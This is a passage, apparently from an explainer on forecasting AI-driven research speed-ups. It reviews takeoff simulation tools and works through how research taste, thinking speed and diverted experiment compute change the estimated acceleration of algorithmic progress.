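- Forethought's online tool accepts the four main parameters of its simulation and the share of progress that comes from software. It takes the initial speed-up directly, so a result from the formula above can go straight in. But the tool assumes that AI already does all the research, so it is the wrong place to enter today's 4x.
- Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Davidson's 2023 framework, with a playground for entering parameters.
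- The playground for GATE, also from Epoch AI, lets users save simulations and compare them side by side. Epoch AI warns that unintuitive results may be errors in the optimization, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the output jumps. Values of ρ very far below zero or very close to it are especially likely to cause trouble. GATE has no labor multiplier, so it can't do this conversion.
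- The AI Futures Model has a website with five main sliders and switches that turn off parts of the model. It comes closest to the conversion, because today's coding uplift is one of its parameters.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out improvements in research taste. Taste multiplies everything else in the AI Futures Model, so one can multiply the formula's result by the improvement in taste. With λ and α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.155, ten times the labor makes progress 1.7x as fast, and making taste 1.5 times better raises this to 2.6x. The company would need 64 times the labor to reach 2.6x from labor alone. With ρ at −2, no amount of labor could match the gain from taste.

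Better algorithms also improve AI's research taste. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that, for AI that already matches top experts, a tenfold rise in effective compute could give 3x as many copies, 1.25x the speed and about 1.2 standard deviations more ability. If each standard deviation of ability improves taste by 1.5x, as in the AI Futures Model, research goes about 2.4x as fast. Treating the tenfold rise as ten times as many copies gives only 1.7x.

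The gain in ability is the weakest part of this estimate. Redwood Research based it partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Exam takers don't vary in the same ways as AI researchers, and Redwood Research describes its post as speculative.

The calculation so far also omits thinking speed. A hundredfold increase in labor can come from more researchers, faster thinking, or both. With the same parameter values, progress is 2.9x as fast with 100 copies of each researcher at normal speed, 4.5x as fast with 10 copies at ten times the speed, and 6.7x as fast with one copy at a hundred times the speed. If ρ is −2 instead, all three give 1.4x, because experiments limit progress equally in each case.

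Speed estimates often combine several factors. Redwood Research expects AI researchers at the point of full automation to work at 50x human speed. It gets this figure by multiplying 3x from working around the clock, 5x from faster thinking, 2x from better coordination and 2x from switching between stronger and faster models, then rounding down from 60x. Better coordination would also raise λ, so anyone who uses both the full 50x and a higher λ counts the coordination gain twice.

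Finally, the formula holds experiment compute fixed, but running AI assistants takes chips away from experiments. If a laboratory gets its fourfold labor by moving 10% of its experiment compute to assistants, its speed-up falls from 1.4x to 1.3x. If it moves 25%, the speed-up falls to 1.2x, and if it moves half, the laboratory ends up slightly slower than it was without AI. With ρ at −2, moving 25% is enough to cancel the gain.

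In the other direction, a laboratory with plenty of labor has good reason to buy more chips. Suppose it spends equal amounts on staff and experiment compute, and AI makes the staff ten times as productive. If it cuts spending on staff by 40% and spends the savings on chips, labor is six times its old level and compute is 1.4 times. With ρ at −0.65, algorithms then improve 1.8x as fast instead of 1.6x. But new chips take months to arrive, so a survey in the month after a model's release won't reflect this change.
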